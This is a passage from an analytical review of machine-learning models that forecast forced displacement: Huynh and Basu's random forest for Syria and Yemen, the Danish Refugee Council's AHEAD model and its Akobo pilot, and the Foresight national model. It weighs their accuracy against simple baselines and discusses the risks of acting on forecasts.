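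The simple rules also had nothing to repeat or average when a route had no past flows on record, and Huynh and Basu note that the rules produced many mistaken forecasts of zero. The data include only routes that someone was recorded using, so these forecasts were bound to be wrong. They also produce large errors on a log scale. With natural logarithms, forecasting zero when 400 people come is an error of about 6, four times the forest's RMSE in Syria. If about one in twenty no-change forecasts failed this way, that alone could account for the forest's lead there, but the paper does not report how many did. A fairer simple rule would have used a typical flow for a new route when there were no past flows.

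The forest was imprecise even on the log scale. Its error of 1.49 means being off by a factor of about 4.4, so it might forecast 230 or 4,400 people for a flow of 1,000. The factor for the no-change forecast was about 7.5.

Training the models on logarithms was still justified. The Huynh and Basu supplement compares them with versions trained on raw counts. Switching the Syrian forest to raw counts barely changed its RMSE but raised its average miss from 2,238 people to 3,358, which is worse than either simple rule. A few very large flows evidently distorted the forecasts for ordinary routes.

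But training on logarithms tends to make forecasts too low once they are converted back into numbers of people. Suppose three similar past cases had flows of 10, 100 and 10,000 people. Their average is 3,370, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives 215. Although 215 is closer to a typical flow, it is much too low for estimating a province's total arrivals by adding up its routes. The researchers plotted arrivals by province, but the error scores they reported are for individual routes.

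### Calling rises and falls

Huynh and Basu put every case into one of two groups, "increase" or "not an increase", and the forest chose the right group in 70 per cent of cases in Syria and 74 per cent in Yemen. A no-change forecast, which never predicts an increase, was right in 59 per cent of cases in Syria and 60 per cent in Yemen, presumably because that is how often flows did not rise. The forest therefore improved on it by only 11 percentage points in Syria and 14 in Yemen.

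The historical mean is a harder baseline to beat. It predicts a fall after an unusually busy month and a rise after a quiet one, and it got the direction right 63 per cent of the time in Syria and 67 per cent in Yemen. The forest beat it by seven percentage points in each country. The margin is useful, although the measure treats a rise from 100 people to 101 the same as a rise from 100 to 50,000. Precision and recall for large rises would have been more informative, but the paper does not include them.

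The researchers acknowledge that the forest followed the general level of arrivals in each province but sometimes missed sudden spikes. They suggest that the conflict measure partly explains this, because it counted violent events regardless of size, so a skirmish and the bombardment of a city could each count as one event. Training on logarithms probably made the problem worse.

### What the model relied on

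The strongest predictor was the previous month's flow on the same route, followed by distance. Most displaced people stayed in their home province, so a distance of zero usually meant a large flow. Food prices and conflict also ranked highly. Huynh and Basu took this plausible ranking as a sign that the models had learned patterns rather than noise.

The ranking cannot show how much the price and conflict data improved the forecasts. That would require comparing the full forest with one that had only past flows, distance and the date, and the researchers did not publish such a comparison. It would have been particularly useful because a forest can combine last month's flow with the usual level for similar routes without any data on the war, which the two simple rules in the test could not do. In Somalia, Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz found that even plain averages did much better than repeating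 the last value.

The price data are also questionable. In Yemen, 46 per cent of the values were missing, compared with 6 per cent in Syria. The researchers filled each gap with the median of the values available for that month, which removes local price differences that might explain why people leave one province for another. The food price was a median across goods as different as cheese and wheat, so it could change if surveyors found cheese one month and not the next, even if no individual price had changed.

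Unrecorded flows are a bigger problem because, as in Somalia, a gap could mean either that nobody moved or that surveyors had no access. Huynh and Basu dropped all rows with gaps, arguing that aid workers probably could not reach those areas either, so forecasts for them would be of little use. That is reasonable for places that stay closed, but an agency may still want to know how many people are likely to come once a road opens.

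Dropping the rows also made the test easier than real forecasting. Over 24 months, Syria's 196 routes could have produced 4,704 rows, but the data contain about a third of that. The models only had to estimate how many people moved on a route in months when someone was known to have moved, and a real forecaster would not know in advance which routes and months those were.

In the supplement, the researchers also raise the concern that if the model were used live, armed groups could use public forecasts to target civilians. They published their code and data anyway, reasoning that anyone could build a similar model from public sources and that openness would at least allow discussion of the risk.

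### Later work in Yemen

Few follow-ups have been published for either country. *Modeling movement* (Harrison, 2020) describes a pilot that modelled flows between Yemen's districts, which are smaller than provinces. The pilot used IOM's displacement data along with data on conflict, terrain, population density and economic activity. It produced a web platform where users could click on a district and simulate movement to nearby districts.

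Harrison reported that the models accurately predicted the size of inflows about 80 per cent of the time, but did not explain how close a forecast had to be to count as accurate, how the models were tested or how well a simple rule would have done. The figure therefore cannot be compared with Huynh and Basu's results and is weak evidence that forecasting by district improved accuracy.

Data for such small areas are also patchy. In *Reconstructing subdistrict-level population denominators in Yemen after six years of armed conflict*, Checchi and Koum Besson (2022) had to fill in missing subdistricts in the displacement records before they could estimate each subdistrict's population.

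### Returns to Syria

In Syria, the main direction of movement has since reversed. After the Assad government fell in December 2024, about 1.3 million refugees returned during 2025 and nearly 2 million IDPs went back to their places of origin, according to UNHCR. New displacement, mainly in the coastal areas and As-Sweida, involved 162,500 people, about one-twelfth the number of IDPs who returned. *Syrian refugees* (2026), from UNRIC, the UN's information centre for Western Europe, puts refugee returns since December 2024 at around 1.8 million.

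A model trained on the flows of 2016 and 2017 would be of little help in predicting returns. Its strongest input is the previous month's movement from one province to another, which gives little indication of when people will start going back. Returns also depend on things the model did not include, such as whether a house is habitable and how a host country treats refugees.

Planners predicted returns to Syria surprisingly well without a published machine-learning model. In early 2025, they projected that 1.5 million refugees and 2 million IDPs would return that year, which UNHCR describes as approximately in line with actual returns. A no-change forecast would have predicted fewer than half a million refugee returns. The planners knew that the government had fallen, which was more useful for this forecast than several years of monthly data.

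Refugees' stated plans were a less reliable signal. The share who intended to return within a year rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to 27 per cent in January 2025, then fell to 14 per cent by December, while people kept returning in large numbers. UNHCR found that most of the recent returns were by households that had not said they planned to return soon.

### The 2026 surge in Yemen

The opposite happened in Yemen. IOM recorded just over 4,600 newly displaced people in the first quarter of 2026 and 2,790 in the second, the Yemeni news site Alwahdawi reported in *IOM: 2,800 newly displaced in Yemen in three months* (2026). About half of the households displaced in the second quarter left for economic reasons linked to the war, and 38 per cent left because they feared for their safety. By 22 August, the total for the year had passed 13,000, Almontasaf reported in *More than 13,000 displaced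 in Yemen since the start of 2026* (2026).

Fighting between the Houthis and Saudi-backed government forces resumed in early September. Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *More than 200,000 people displaced since fighting in Yemen began* that IOM's count of displaced people had risen from 76,000 in mid-September to more than 200,000 by 7 October. By late November, IOM had counted over 365,000 people displaced since June, according to Khabar Agency's *IOM Reports Over 365,000 Displaced in Yemen Following Recent Military Escalation* (2026).

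If IOM's counts are comparable, displacement had already risen before September, from roughly 200 people a week in the second quarter to about 750 a week in July and August. A model that relied on the previous month's flow might have forecast a few thousand people for September. It could have adjusted in October, using September's figures, but by then tens of thousands of people had fled.

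## Burkina Faso and South Sudan: the AHEAD model and acting on a forecast

It is unclear whether any aid office ever acted on a Jetson forecast. The Danish Refugee Council planned for action from the outset when it began work in 2020 on AHEAD (Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement), a model for provinces and districts. AHEAD forecasts how many internally displaced people an area will have in three to four months. In 2024, the council tried using that lead time in Burkina Faso to bring in supplies before people arrived, and in South Sudan to start talks between hostile communities before anyone fled.

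Kjærum and Madsen (2025), both of the Danish Refugee Council, describe the AHEAD model and its tests in *Pushing the boundaries of anticipatory action using machine learning*. They built AHEAD for the Liptako-Gourma region, which spans parts of Burkina Faso, Mali and Niger, but report its accuracy only for Burkina Faso.

### How the model works

AHEAD forecasts a stock, and it starts from the stock of the month before:

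$$D_{s,t} = D_{s,t-1} + \beta x_t + \varepsilon_t$$

- $D_{s,t}$ is the number of IDPs in area $s$ in month $t$, and $D_{s,t-1}$ is the number one month earlier.
- $x_t$ is a list of conditions in the area and its neighbours, such as the number of violent events.
- $\beta$ holds a weight for each condition, which the program estimates from past data.
- $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the change that the conditions do not explain.

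Suppose a province had 20,000 IDPs last month and 12 violent events this month. If the weight for violent events were 50, they would add 600 people, for a total of 20,600 before the other conditions are included. If all the weights were zero, the model would predict last month's figure, which is the no-change forecast. Comparing AHEAD with the no-change forecast therefore tests directly whether the data on violence, food and other conditions help.

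Four of the inputs come from ACLED: violent events, kidnappings and looting, attacks by extremist groups, and deaths from violence against civilians. The others are food prices, vegetation health, the death rate among small children, the share of people in a food crisis or worse, and an index of how safe people feel. The food-crisis figures come from the Cadre Harmonisé, West Africa's regional food-security assessment. The safety index comes from Project 21, a survey that aid agencies run in the Sahel. Kjærum and Madsen include conditions in neighbouring areas because they assume that most people do not flee far.

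The model also uses the same weights for every province and does not change them over time. This lets the program learn from all the provinces at once, but it is a strong assumption. In the equation as written, an attack adds as many IDPs in a sparsely populated province as in a crowded one, and as many in the fifth year of a war as in the first. One advantage of a weighted sum over a random forest is that its forecasts can go above anything in the training data, because doubling the number of attacks doubles their contribution to the forecast.

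The equation uses the conditions in month $t$, which are unknown four months ahead. A live forecast has to use either older data or a guess about the coming months, and Kjærum and Madsen do not explain which they chose. The choice affects how far readers can trust their test, because a hindcast that used data on the violence that followed would be easier than a live forecast.

### Missing months and repeated figures

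Agencies publish local displacement figures for the Sahel at irregular intervals. AHEAD, a Bayesian state-space model, assumes that the stock of displaced people exists every month, whether or not anyone reports it, and estimates a range of plausible values for the months with no report. Hoffmann Pham and Luengo-Oroz instead dropped the months without arrivals in Somalia, and Huynh and Basu did much the same in Syria and Yemen.

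If a province had 20,000 IDPs in January and 23,000 in April, the program treats the February and March figures as additional unknowns and estimates them along with the weights. If violence jumped in March, most plausible paths will show most of the increase in that month. This method lets the developers use every count they have, however far apart the counts are. But the estimated months partly reflect the model's own assumption that violence drives displacement, so they can't serve as evidence for that assumption.

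Many of the datasets also contain long runs of identical values, and Kjærum and Madsen suspect that someone simply entered the old number again. If these runs were treated as accurate, the data would show months of heavy fighting with no new displacement, and the model's weights for violence would shrink towards zero. The developers therefore made AHEAD a hurdle model, which predicts separately whether the figure changes and, if it does, by how much.

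The hurdle protects the weights, but it cannot distinguish periods without displacement from periods when enumerators did not count it. The test results have the same ambiguity. When enumerators return after a long gap, several months of displacement can show up as a single jump, and a model that predicted the increase in the right month will appear to have missed it.

### Results in Burkina Faso

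For the hindcasts, Kjærum and Madsen chose seven past dates. For each date, they trained the model on earlier data and forecast the number of IDPs in each of Burkina Faso's 45 provinces four months later, producing 315 forecasts. They compared the model with the no-change forecast and with a simple rule that assumed displacement in each province would continue at its average monthly rate over the previous 24 months.

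AHEAD's MAPE was 15 per cent, against 21 per cent for both rules. Its error was therefore 29 per cent lower, which is a clear gain. A low percentage error means more here than it often does for a stock, because these stocks changed by about a fifth in four months on average. The size of that change is known because it equals the error of a no-change forecast.

The gain is less certain than it would be with 315 independent forecasts, because these cover only seven dates and the same war affected all 45 provinces on each date. MAPE also gives small provinces a lot of weight, and Kjærum and Madsen do not report the error in numbers of people, which would show how accurate AHEAD was where most IDPs live.

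The model did much worse where displacement rose fastest. In the quarter of cases with the largest relative increases, above 35.4 per cent, the average error was 34 per cent. The other three-quarters must then have averaged about 9 per cent. In the quarter with the largest absolute increases, more than 4,759 people over three months, the average error was 21 per cent.

An error of 34 per cent could still be an improvement on a no-change forecast, which is 26 per cent too low if a stock grows by 35.4 per cent and misses by more if it grows faster. But Kjærum and Madsen give the simple rules' errors only for all the cases together, so readers cannot tell how much the model helped in the provinces that most needed a warning. They acknowledge that the model, like many displacement models, has difficulty with new crises and unprecedented escalations. Its errors were nearly balanced, with 52 per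 cent of the forecasts too low.

### From a number to a warning

An aid team that wants to act early needs a threshold for acting on a forecast. Kjærum and Madsen tested a rule that triggers action when the model forecasts a rise of more than 1,200 IDPs, and counted how often such a rise followed.

| | Rise above 1,200 | No such rise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 102 | 44 | 146 |
| No warning | 53 | 116 | 169 |
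| Total | 155 | 160 | 315 |

The three measures for warnings follow from the table:

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{102}{146} = 70\% \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{102}{155} = 66\% \qquad \text{Accuracy} = \frac{102+116}{315} = 69\%$$

Thirty per cent of the model's warnings were false alarms, and it missed about a third of the rises. There was no such rise in 160 of the 315 cases, so always predicting no such rise would have been right 51 per cent of the time. The model beat that by 18 percentage points, which is real skill. Accuracy is a fair measure here because the two outcomes were almost equally common.

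Always giving the same answer is a weak baseline, however. The rule based on the past 24 months could also produce warnings, one for every province where displacement had been growing by more than 400 people a month. A fixed list of the worst-affected provinces might do quite well too, because the threshold is the same everywhere and provinces with large displaced populations will cross it more often. Kjærum and Madsen compared the model's percentage error with that of simple rules, but did not compare their warnings.

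Whether missing a third of rises is acceptable depends on how much early action costs and how much loss it prevents. Suppose that acting in a province costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of $L$ units if a rise follows. Over the 315 cases, following the model would cost 146 units for acting on every warning, plus $53L$ for the rises it missed. Acting every time would cost 315, and never acting would cost $155L$. Following the model is the cheapest option only if $L$ is between about 1.4 and 3.2. If $L$ is higher, acting every time is cheapest, because rises above 1,200 were so common. Aid agencies can rarely afford to act everywhere, though, so the warnings are more useful for deciding where to spend a limited budget. A province with a warning had a 70 per cent chance of a rise, compared with 49 per cent for a province picked at random.

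#### The higher threshold

According to Kjærum and Madsen, with a threshold of 10,000 people the model would trigger action 12 per cent of the time, and the decision whether to act would be right 90 per cent of the time. That is well above 69 per cent, but surges of that size are rarer, so never acting would also be right more often. The developers do not report how many such surges there were.

Their two percentages do set limits. Let $f$ be false alarms as a percentage of all cases. Alarms make up 12 per cent of cases, so correct alarms are $12 - f$. Wrong decisions make up 10 per cent, so misses are $10 - f$. The share of cases with a surge is the sum of correct alarms and misses:

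$$(12 - f) + (10 - f) = 22 - 2f$$

Since $f$ can be anything from 0 to 10, surges could have occurred in anywhere from 2 to 22 per cent of cases.

| False alarms | Correct alarms | Misses | Surges | Accuracy of never acting | Model's precision | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12% | 10% | 22% | 78% | 100% | 55% |
| 6% | 6% | 4% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| 10% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 98% | 17% | 100% |

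Accuracy of 90 per cent is compatible with every row of the table. The first row describes an excellent warning system whose alarms are all correct. In the last row, five of every six alarms are false, and never acting would have been right more often than the model. The model beats never acting on accuracy only if more than half its alarms are correct. Rises above 4,759 made up a quarter of cases, so rises above 10,000 must have been less common, but this barely narrows the range of possibilities.

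### The Akobo pilot

Anticipatory action means helping people before a forecast shock arrives or reaches its worst. Aid agencies do this mainly for floods, storms and droughts, where they can rely on weather forecasts. Only one of the 47 schemes that Kjærum and Madsen cite from a global overview for 2023 dealt with population movement.

UNHCR was unprepared when the Rohingya fled Myanmar in 2017. Three weeks before the flight began, the agency's own monitoring tool rated the risk of an emergency in Bangladesh as medium. The agency had a small team there and little emergency stock, and it had to import supplies and fly in specialists after people had started to cross the border.

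The Danish Refugee Council set up its South Sudan pilot in Akobo, a town on the Ethiopian border. The main cause of displacement there was violence between the Lou Nuer and the Murle, which tends to escalate through cattle raids, abductions and revenge killings. In December 2022, four days of clashes killed 56 people. The organisation worked with local peace committees, who listed the signs that usually come before an attack. Together they agreed on a plan with three stages:

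1. If the model forecasts at least 1,000 more displaced people, staff mobilise, assess needs and identify the households that would require help.
2. If people also feel unsafe on the edge of town, or families there start moving into the centre, the peace committees of the different communities begin a dialogue.
3. If raids, abductions and killings then increase, or young men disappear from the markets because they are mobilising, the dialogue intensifies. Staff also share warnings with communities and other agencies, and bring in relief supplies.

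The order depends on the consequences of a false alarm. A needs assessment is inexpensive and useful even if nobody flees, so a forecast alone is enough to start one. Relief supplies are expensive, and a public warning can frighten people into selling their animals or leaving home unnecessarily, so Kjærum and Madsen want the community's signs to confirm the forecast before either of these actions.

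A forecast alone would have been weak grounds for expensive action in Akobo. The county had 24,215 displaced people and returnees in 2024, according to CSRF, a South Sudan research facility. Kjærum and Madsen report no accuracy figures for South Sudan, but if the model's typical error there were 15 per cent of the displaced population, as in Burkina Faso, it would be off by around 3,600 people in Akobo, more than three times the rise that triggers the first stage.

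#### How good the community signs are

The case for local signs is plausible but rests on little data. South Sudan had too few interviews for a statistical test, so Kjærum and Madsen used Project 21 data from the Sahel. They assembled 246 cases, each an area in a particular week with at least 30 interviews over the preceding four weeks, and tested whether low freedom of movement comes before violence. A rule that predicted a violent month wherever 40 per cent of people or fewer felt free to move around was right 81 per cent of the time.

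They defined a violent month as one in the top quarter, with more than 29.25 conflict events. A forecast that never predicted a violent month would therefore be right about 75 per cent of the time, and using the survey question adds about six percentage points. They do not mention testing the 40 per cent cut-off on separate data, so even this gain may be partly luck. The test also concerns violence, which does not always lead to displacement.

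Kjærum and Madsen could not test the forecast and the survey together because the two datasets overlapped too little. Requiring both should reduce false alarms but will also increase the number of missed rises. If the community signs were as reliable as the model in Burkina Faso, and their errors were unrelated, requiring both would cut the 44 false alarms to about 12 and raise the 53 misses to about 88. In practice, both respond to violence, so they would probably make some of the same mistakes and the change would be smaller. A team that fears wasted supplies more than a late response might accept that trade-off.

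### Whether acting early helped

In mid-May 2024, the model forecast that 1,500 people would flee in the Akobo area over the next three months, according to the Danish Refugee Council's *Anticipatory Action for conflict-induced displacement in South Sudan* (2025). Violent incidents, restrictions on movement and the recruitment of children into armed groups had all increased. The organisation responded with dialogue between communities and other work to ease tensions.

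Its partners report that the action reduced violence and displacement, saved up to €6.60 for every euro spent and averted costs of up to €600,000. These results appear in *Scaling Anticipatory Humanitarian Action for Displacement (AHEAD)*, a page on Anticipation Hub, a platform for agencies that do this kind of work. ACLED's *Helping the Danish Refugee Council anticipate and prevent forced displacement* puts the number of displacements prevented at 2,800.

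That is nearly twice as many people as the model had forecast would flee. The forecast may have been too low, but then the estimate of what would have happened without the dialogue must come from somewhere other than the model, and the return on spending depends heavily on that estimate. If the two upper figures belong together, the action cost about €91,000 and saved about €214 for each of the 2,800 people. If it had kept only the forecast 1,500 people at home, the return would be about 3.5 instead of 6.6.

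The main evidence that the dialogue worked is that violence fell more in Akobo than in neighbouring counties where nobody acted early, as Anticipation Hub (2025) reports in a briefing. But other peace efforts could also have calmed the county. The UN mission brought Murle and Lou Nuer youth leaders together in December 2023 and saw hopeful signs by the following March, according to its account in Future Media News (2024). In early April, five or six weeks before the forecast, Nuer, Dinka and Murle representatives met in Akobo town and agreed on joint structures for managing conflict, according to the *Communiqué* (2024) in PA-X, a database of peace agreements.

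The trigger also makes a good result more likely, whether or not the action works. The Danish Refugee Council acted when violence was unusually high, and such violence often subsides by itself. In Burkina Faso, 30 per cent of warnings were not followed by a large rise, and a dialogue held after one of these false alarms would look like a success. One activation is not enough to tell these explanations apart. With many more, the organisation could choose at random which warnings to act on when it cannot afford to act on all of them, then compare the places where it acted with those where it did not.

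*Lessons learned* (Easton-Calabria, 2024) evaluated both pilots through interviews and other qualitative research. These methods can show whether staff and communities found the process useful, but they are poorly suited to estimating how many people would have fled without the pilots.

The pilot in Burkina Faso is easier to judge in principle because it did not try to prevent displacement. *Demystifying anticipatory action for displacement* (Easton-Calabria, Huhn and Campo, 2025) describes how AHEAD forecast a large influx into Dédougou department in 2024. Staff worked with local alert committees to prepare residents for the newcomers, store household goods, find housing sites and draft plans for water and sanitation. These measures should not stop people from coming, so one could compare the forecast with the number of arrivals, but Easton-Calabria and colleagues give neither figure.

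WFP, the UN's food agency, says pilot data show that the average response time in Burkina Faso fell from 80 days to 40. This is probably the most credible benefit so far, because it does not depend on guessing how much violence a meeting prevented, and a family that gets shelter 40 days sooner is better off. The figures would be more convincing with details of how many responses went into each average and whether those responses were of similar size.

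### Risks of acting before people flee

Kjærum and Madsen take the political risks of forecasting seriously. An aid organisation that prepares for violence in a particular district implies that the authorities will either fail to protect people there or attack them. It can then lose the neutrality on which its access depends. Kjærum and Madsen quote Wagner and Jaime (2020), who warned that responding to predicted conflict could be too political and work against humanitarian goals.

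Sharing forecasts with local authorities may reduce the offence and gives them a chance to act. Kjærum and Madsen recognise that this fails where the authorities are fighting in the conflict. In those cases they would rely on peace committees, religious organisations, charities and other local groups, which know the conflict and can pass on warnings. But these groups are also part of the local conflict, and in a small town people will know which community each committee member belongs to.

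Early warning can also cause the flight it is meant to prepare for. Families may leave or sell their animals because of a forecast that turns out to be wrong, and officials may accuse the organisation of encouraging people to go. The staged plan addresses part of this problem well, because communities receive warnings only after their own signs agree with the forecast, when many families will have noticed the danger anyway. Easton-Calabria and colleagues, discussing help for people on the move, also warn that planning for displacement can make it seem legitimate.

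The most serious risk is that an armed group uses a forecast. If one side learns that an area is likely to see fighting and displacement, it may attack first. Kjærum and Madsen respond with careful conflict analysis and adaptation to each setting, which may help a team decide where not to work but does little once a forecast is public. They have published the model's code, and WFP has published a dashboard of AHEAD's three-month forecasts. Anyone could build a similar model, as Huynh and Basu argued when they published theirs, but a forecast under a UN agency's name may carry more authority than one a militia makes itself.

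### Expansion in 2025 and 2026

The Danish Refugee Council is extending the approach to seven countries: Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Myanmar, Niger, South Sudan, Uganda and Yemen. The Dutch foreign ministry is paying for the programme, which runs until December 2027. When Anticipation Hub described the programme, its systems were still being built and the first activations were due in 2026. WFP is testing AHEAD in DR Congo, Ethiopia and Sudan. In June 2026 the Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation, funded a further two years of work in Nigeria and Colombia. According to its *Danish Refugee Council* (2026), forecasts will lead to mediation between communities in Nigeria and feed into an existing rapid-response scheme in Colombia.

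Pairing forecasts with community signs has become the standard design, but the action now depends on the type of conflict. In Anticipation Hub's *From signals to systems*, staff of the Danish Refugee Council and two partner organisations explain that prevention is realistic mainly where communities fight in recurring cycles and local peace bodies still function, as in parts of Ethiopia and South Sudan. In Myanmar, the aim is to help people protect themselves and move more safely. In Burkina Faso, Niger and Yemen, the aim is to be ready when displaced people arrive.

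Donors and aid workers who met in Nairobi in May 2026 concluded that the remaining obstacles were institutional rather than technical, mainly inflexible funding and slow decisions. AHEAD's results suggest that forecasting is also an obstacle, since the model missed a third of the rises above 1,200 people in the one country with published tests. According to the blog, such models do not necessarily try to predict new crises, and mostly identify places where known causes of displacement are persisting or getting worse.

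Some groups act on forecasts made without a model. In 2026, two Congolese organisations used £200,000 from Start Network, a network of aid agencies, to help about 7,000 people in Mwenga, in eastern DR Congo, before an expected escalation. Anticipation Hub's *Partners anticipate the impacts of conflict* explains that they had no preset trigger. One of the organisations analysed field reports, recent clashes and population movements, and projected that 30,000 to 48,000 people would flee. Comparing such judgements with AHEAD's forecasts for the same districts would show what the model adds to local analysts' knowledge.

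AHEAD may also have less data to draw on. In an analysis listed by ReliefWeb, OCHA warned in April 2026 that funding cuts were causing core data systems in West and Central Africa to collapse, including displacement tracking, market surveys and the Cadre Harmonisé. The model can fill a gap of a few months between two counts, but it cannot replace the counts. When food data are also missing, it has less information about what happened during the gap.

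Akobo has since seen far more displacement than the pilot planned for. Conflict in the county escalated from December 2025, according to the International Rescue Committee (2026), and on 6 March 2026 the army ordered everyone to leave within 72 hours because it was about to begin operations. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Escalating Crisis in Akobo County* (2026) gives a preliminary estimate that more than 200,000 people fled between 7 and 9 March. Aid workers also withdrew. The fighting since December could have raised a forecast for the county, but the order left only three days to act, and the peace committees' dialogue was designed for cattle raids and revenge killings between neighbours.

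## Foresight: national forecasts for Afghanistan, Myanmar and 25 other countries

AHEAD forecasts displacement in a province or town a few months in advance. To decide which countries will need more staff and money in the coming years, the Danish Refugee Council uses an older model, Foresight. It built Foresight with IBM, using funding from the Danish foreign ministry, and put it into use in early 2020. The model covered only Afghanistan and Myanmar at first, and 27 countries by 2025.

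Foresight forecasts the stock of displaced people from a country at the end of each year, but not where they will go. It counts internally displaced people, refugees and asylum seekers together, so a Syrian in Germany and a Syrian in a camp near Idlib each add one to Syria's total.

### From 148 indicators to a forecast

The developers started with interviews in which people on the move explained why they left. They grouped the reasons and looked for national statistics that might measure them. According to the Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023), the model uses 148 indicators from 18 public sources, including the World Bank, ACLED, UN agencies and a database of disasters. The indicators cover the economy, security, governance, the environment and society.

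Nair, Madsen and Kjærum (2023), in *An Explainable Forecasting System for Humanitarian Needs Assessment*, describe a separate gradient-boosting model for each year ahead:

$$\hat{y}_h = f_h(x), \qquad h = 0, 1, 2, 3$$

Here $x$ is the list of indicators for a country, $h$ is the number of years ahead, and $f_h$ is the model trained for that horizon. The model for $h = 0$ estimates the current year. The model for $h = 2$ is trained on past cases in which the outcome came two years after the indicators. The alternative, forecasting one year ahead and feeding the result back in to get the second year, would carry the first year's error forward. One drawback of separate models is that their forecasts may not form a plausible path from year to year.

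Many national statistics are published late, sometimes by several years. When an indicator is out of date, the system extrapolates it to the present from past values. A forecast made in early 2025 may therefore rest partly on estimates for 2024, which tend to continue old trends even if the economy has just collapsed. The system fills gaps in the middle of a series by interpolating linearly between the values on either side. In a hindcast, this can leak later information into earlier years unless the developers redid the interpolation for each past date.

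The dataset is also small for so many indicators. Twenty-six countries with annual figures from 1995 to 2022 would give at most 728 rows, and consecutive years in the same country tend to be very similar. Project Jetson's models for Somalia overfitted even with more rows than that.

Foresight also gives a range around each forecast. The first version based the range on the errors of past forecasts across all countries, but those errors differed greatly between countries. Nair and colleagues switched to a range that should contain the middle half of outcomes, but had too little data to check whether it does. With more than 200 past forecasts, someone could now count how often the outcome fell inside the range.

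### Scenarios and their use in planning

Analysts can use Foresight to estimate what would happen if, for example, conflict increased by 10 per cent. Nair and colleagues decided against doing this by raising the conflict indicators and rerunning the main model, because the training data were sparse and the model's forecasts were not robust to such changes.

This can happen with decision trees. Suppose that a tree splits countries at 1,000 conflict deaths. A 10 per cent increase from 900 to 990 has no effect on that split and might not change the forecast. The same percentage increase from 950 to 1,045 puts the country in a different group, whose average may come from a few countries with little in common, and the forecast could change by a million people.

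The developers instead fitted simple linear regressions to estimate elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in displacement that goes with a 1 per cent change in an input. If $e$ is the elasticity and $c$ is the change in the input as a fraction, the scenario forecast is:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{scenario}} = \hat{y} \times (1 + e \times c)$$

In a hypothetical forecast of 5 million displaced people with an elasticity of 0.4, a 10 per cent increase in conflict would add 4 per cent, bringing the total to 5.2 million. The result is stable and the calculation is easy to follow. But an elasticity estimated from past data measures how conflict and displacement tended to change together, which may differ from the effect of a new outbreak of fighting.

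The estimates for Myanmar are particularly weak because they were not statistically significant. The developers substituted an estimate from 25 countries with a history of displacement, so a Myanmar scenario partly describes a typical displacement crisis elsewhere. The scenarios also can't explain why the main model made its forecast, because the elasticities come from a different model. The developers can therefore call the system explainable only in a limited sense.

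The developers also built a tool for exploring causes, a network of probabilities that links factors such as governance, the economy and displacement. Experts drew the links they considered plausible, and a program used data to choose among them. This kind of network cannot contain loops, so the developers deleted the weakest links wherever a loop appeared. This is a limitation because conflict damages the economy and a damaged economy can feed conflict.

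The scenarios still help to structure discussion. In the Danish Refugee Council's annual planning, a panel of experts describes the most likely developments in a country and judges whether they would force people to leave. Foresight gives the panel a number to start from. By 2023, the organisation had used Foresight in planning at seven country offices and in regional reviews for Asia and West Africa, where managers decide on resources and staffing. It also ran scenarios for the effects of COVID-19, and for Syria if Islamic State returned and US troops withdrew.

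About 100 people a month used Foresight, some of them outside the Danish Refugee Council. According to PreventionWeb, Jade Kahhaleh of the Syrian advocacy network WeExist used it in 2021 to study how displacement affects civil society. Nair and colleagues credit Foresight with making the council think further ahead, but they do not cite a budget or staffing decision that it changed.

### The pilot in Afghanistan and Myanmar

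The developers first tested Foresight on the years 2010 to 2015. They trained it on data from 1995 to 2009 to forecast 2010, added 2010 to forecast 2011, and so on. Nair and colleagues call this cross-validation, but it is a hindcast because each forecast used only data from earlier years. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's *Model Card* (2020), which the developers completed for a UN-run review, also gives the errors of a no-change forecast. The table shows the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) for Foresight and the no-change forecast.

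| | 1 year ahead | 2 years ahead | 3 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, Foresight | 6.9% | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| Afghanistan, no-change | 7.0% | 4.9% | 8.0% |
| Myanmar, Foresight | 8.1% | 15.8% | 20.0% |
| Myanmar, no-change | 15.1% | 19.0% | 22.2% |

Foresight's error for Afghanistan was only 6.9 per cent, but the no-change forecast did equally well because the country's displaced population was large and changed slowly. Foresight helped much more in Myanmar, where it cut the first-year error by nearly half. By the third year, its advantage there had shrunk to 10 per cent.

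Each of these figures averages only five or six forecasts. When the developers extended the first-year test to 2019, Foresight beat the no-change forecast in both countries, with errors of 8 per cent against 11.2 per cent for Afghanistan and 10 per cent against 15.4 per cent for Myanmar. Some of this lead may be luck, because the developers tried several kinds of model and data preparation and kept the combination that did best on past years.

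The longer test included 2017, when close to a million Rohingya fled Myanmar. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that Foresight would have missed this. An average error of 10 per cent can hide such a failure, because nine years with an error of 5 per cent and one with an error of 55 per cent average 10 per cent.

The UN's Centre for Humanitarian Data reviewed the model in July 2020. Its *Model Evaluation Matrix* (2020) rates the model as suitable for national planning in long-running crises with good data, but not for sudden crises, real-time decisions or aid to particular places. The reviewers asked the developers to test the model in more countries, show what it added to a decision, and compare it with a simple linear model.

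These were sensible requests, but the reviewers also listed Afghanistan as an example of strong performance, when the figures for 2010 to 2015 mainly show that the country was easy to forecast. The review explained the model's limits clearly to outsiders but added no new evidence of its accuracy.

### The 214 historical forecasts

The broadest test covers 26 countries. Kjærum and Madsen report a mean error of 19 per cent and a median error of 11 per cent over 214 "historical forecasts", a term they also use for AHEAD's hindcasts in Burkina Faso.

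At least 160 of the 214 forecasts that the Danish Refugee Council's 2023 report describes as "made so far" must be hindcasts, produced after the years they cover. The report measures accuracy mainly over the years 2015 to 2022, and for some countries back to 2010, but Foresight only came into use in 2020. Twenty-six countries over eight years would give 208 forecasts, which is close to the published total. At most, the Council could have made 54 forecasts in advance, covering two countries in 2020 and 26 in each of the next two years. The published averages do not separate these from the hindcasts.

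The gap between the mean and the median shows that a minority of forecasts were very wrong. Kjærum and Madsen found that 60 per cent of the forecasts were too low, and that errors grew with the size of the increase in displacement even more strongly than AHEAD's did. This is a serious weakness in a planning tool, because the largest errors often occur where the most extra money is needed.

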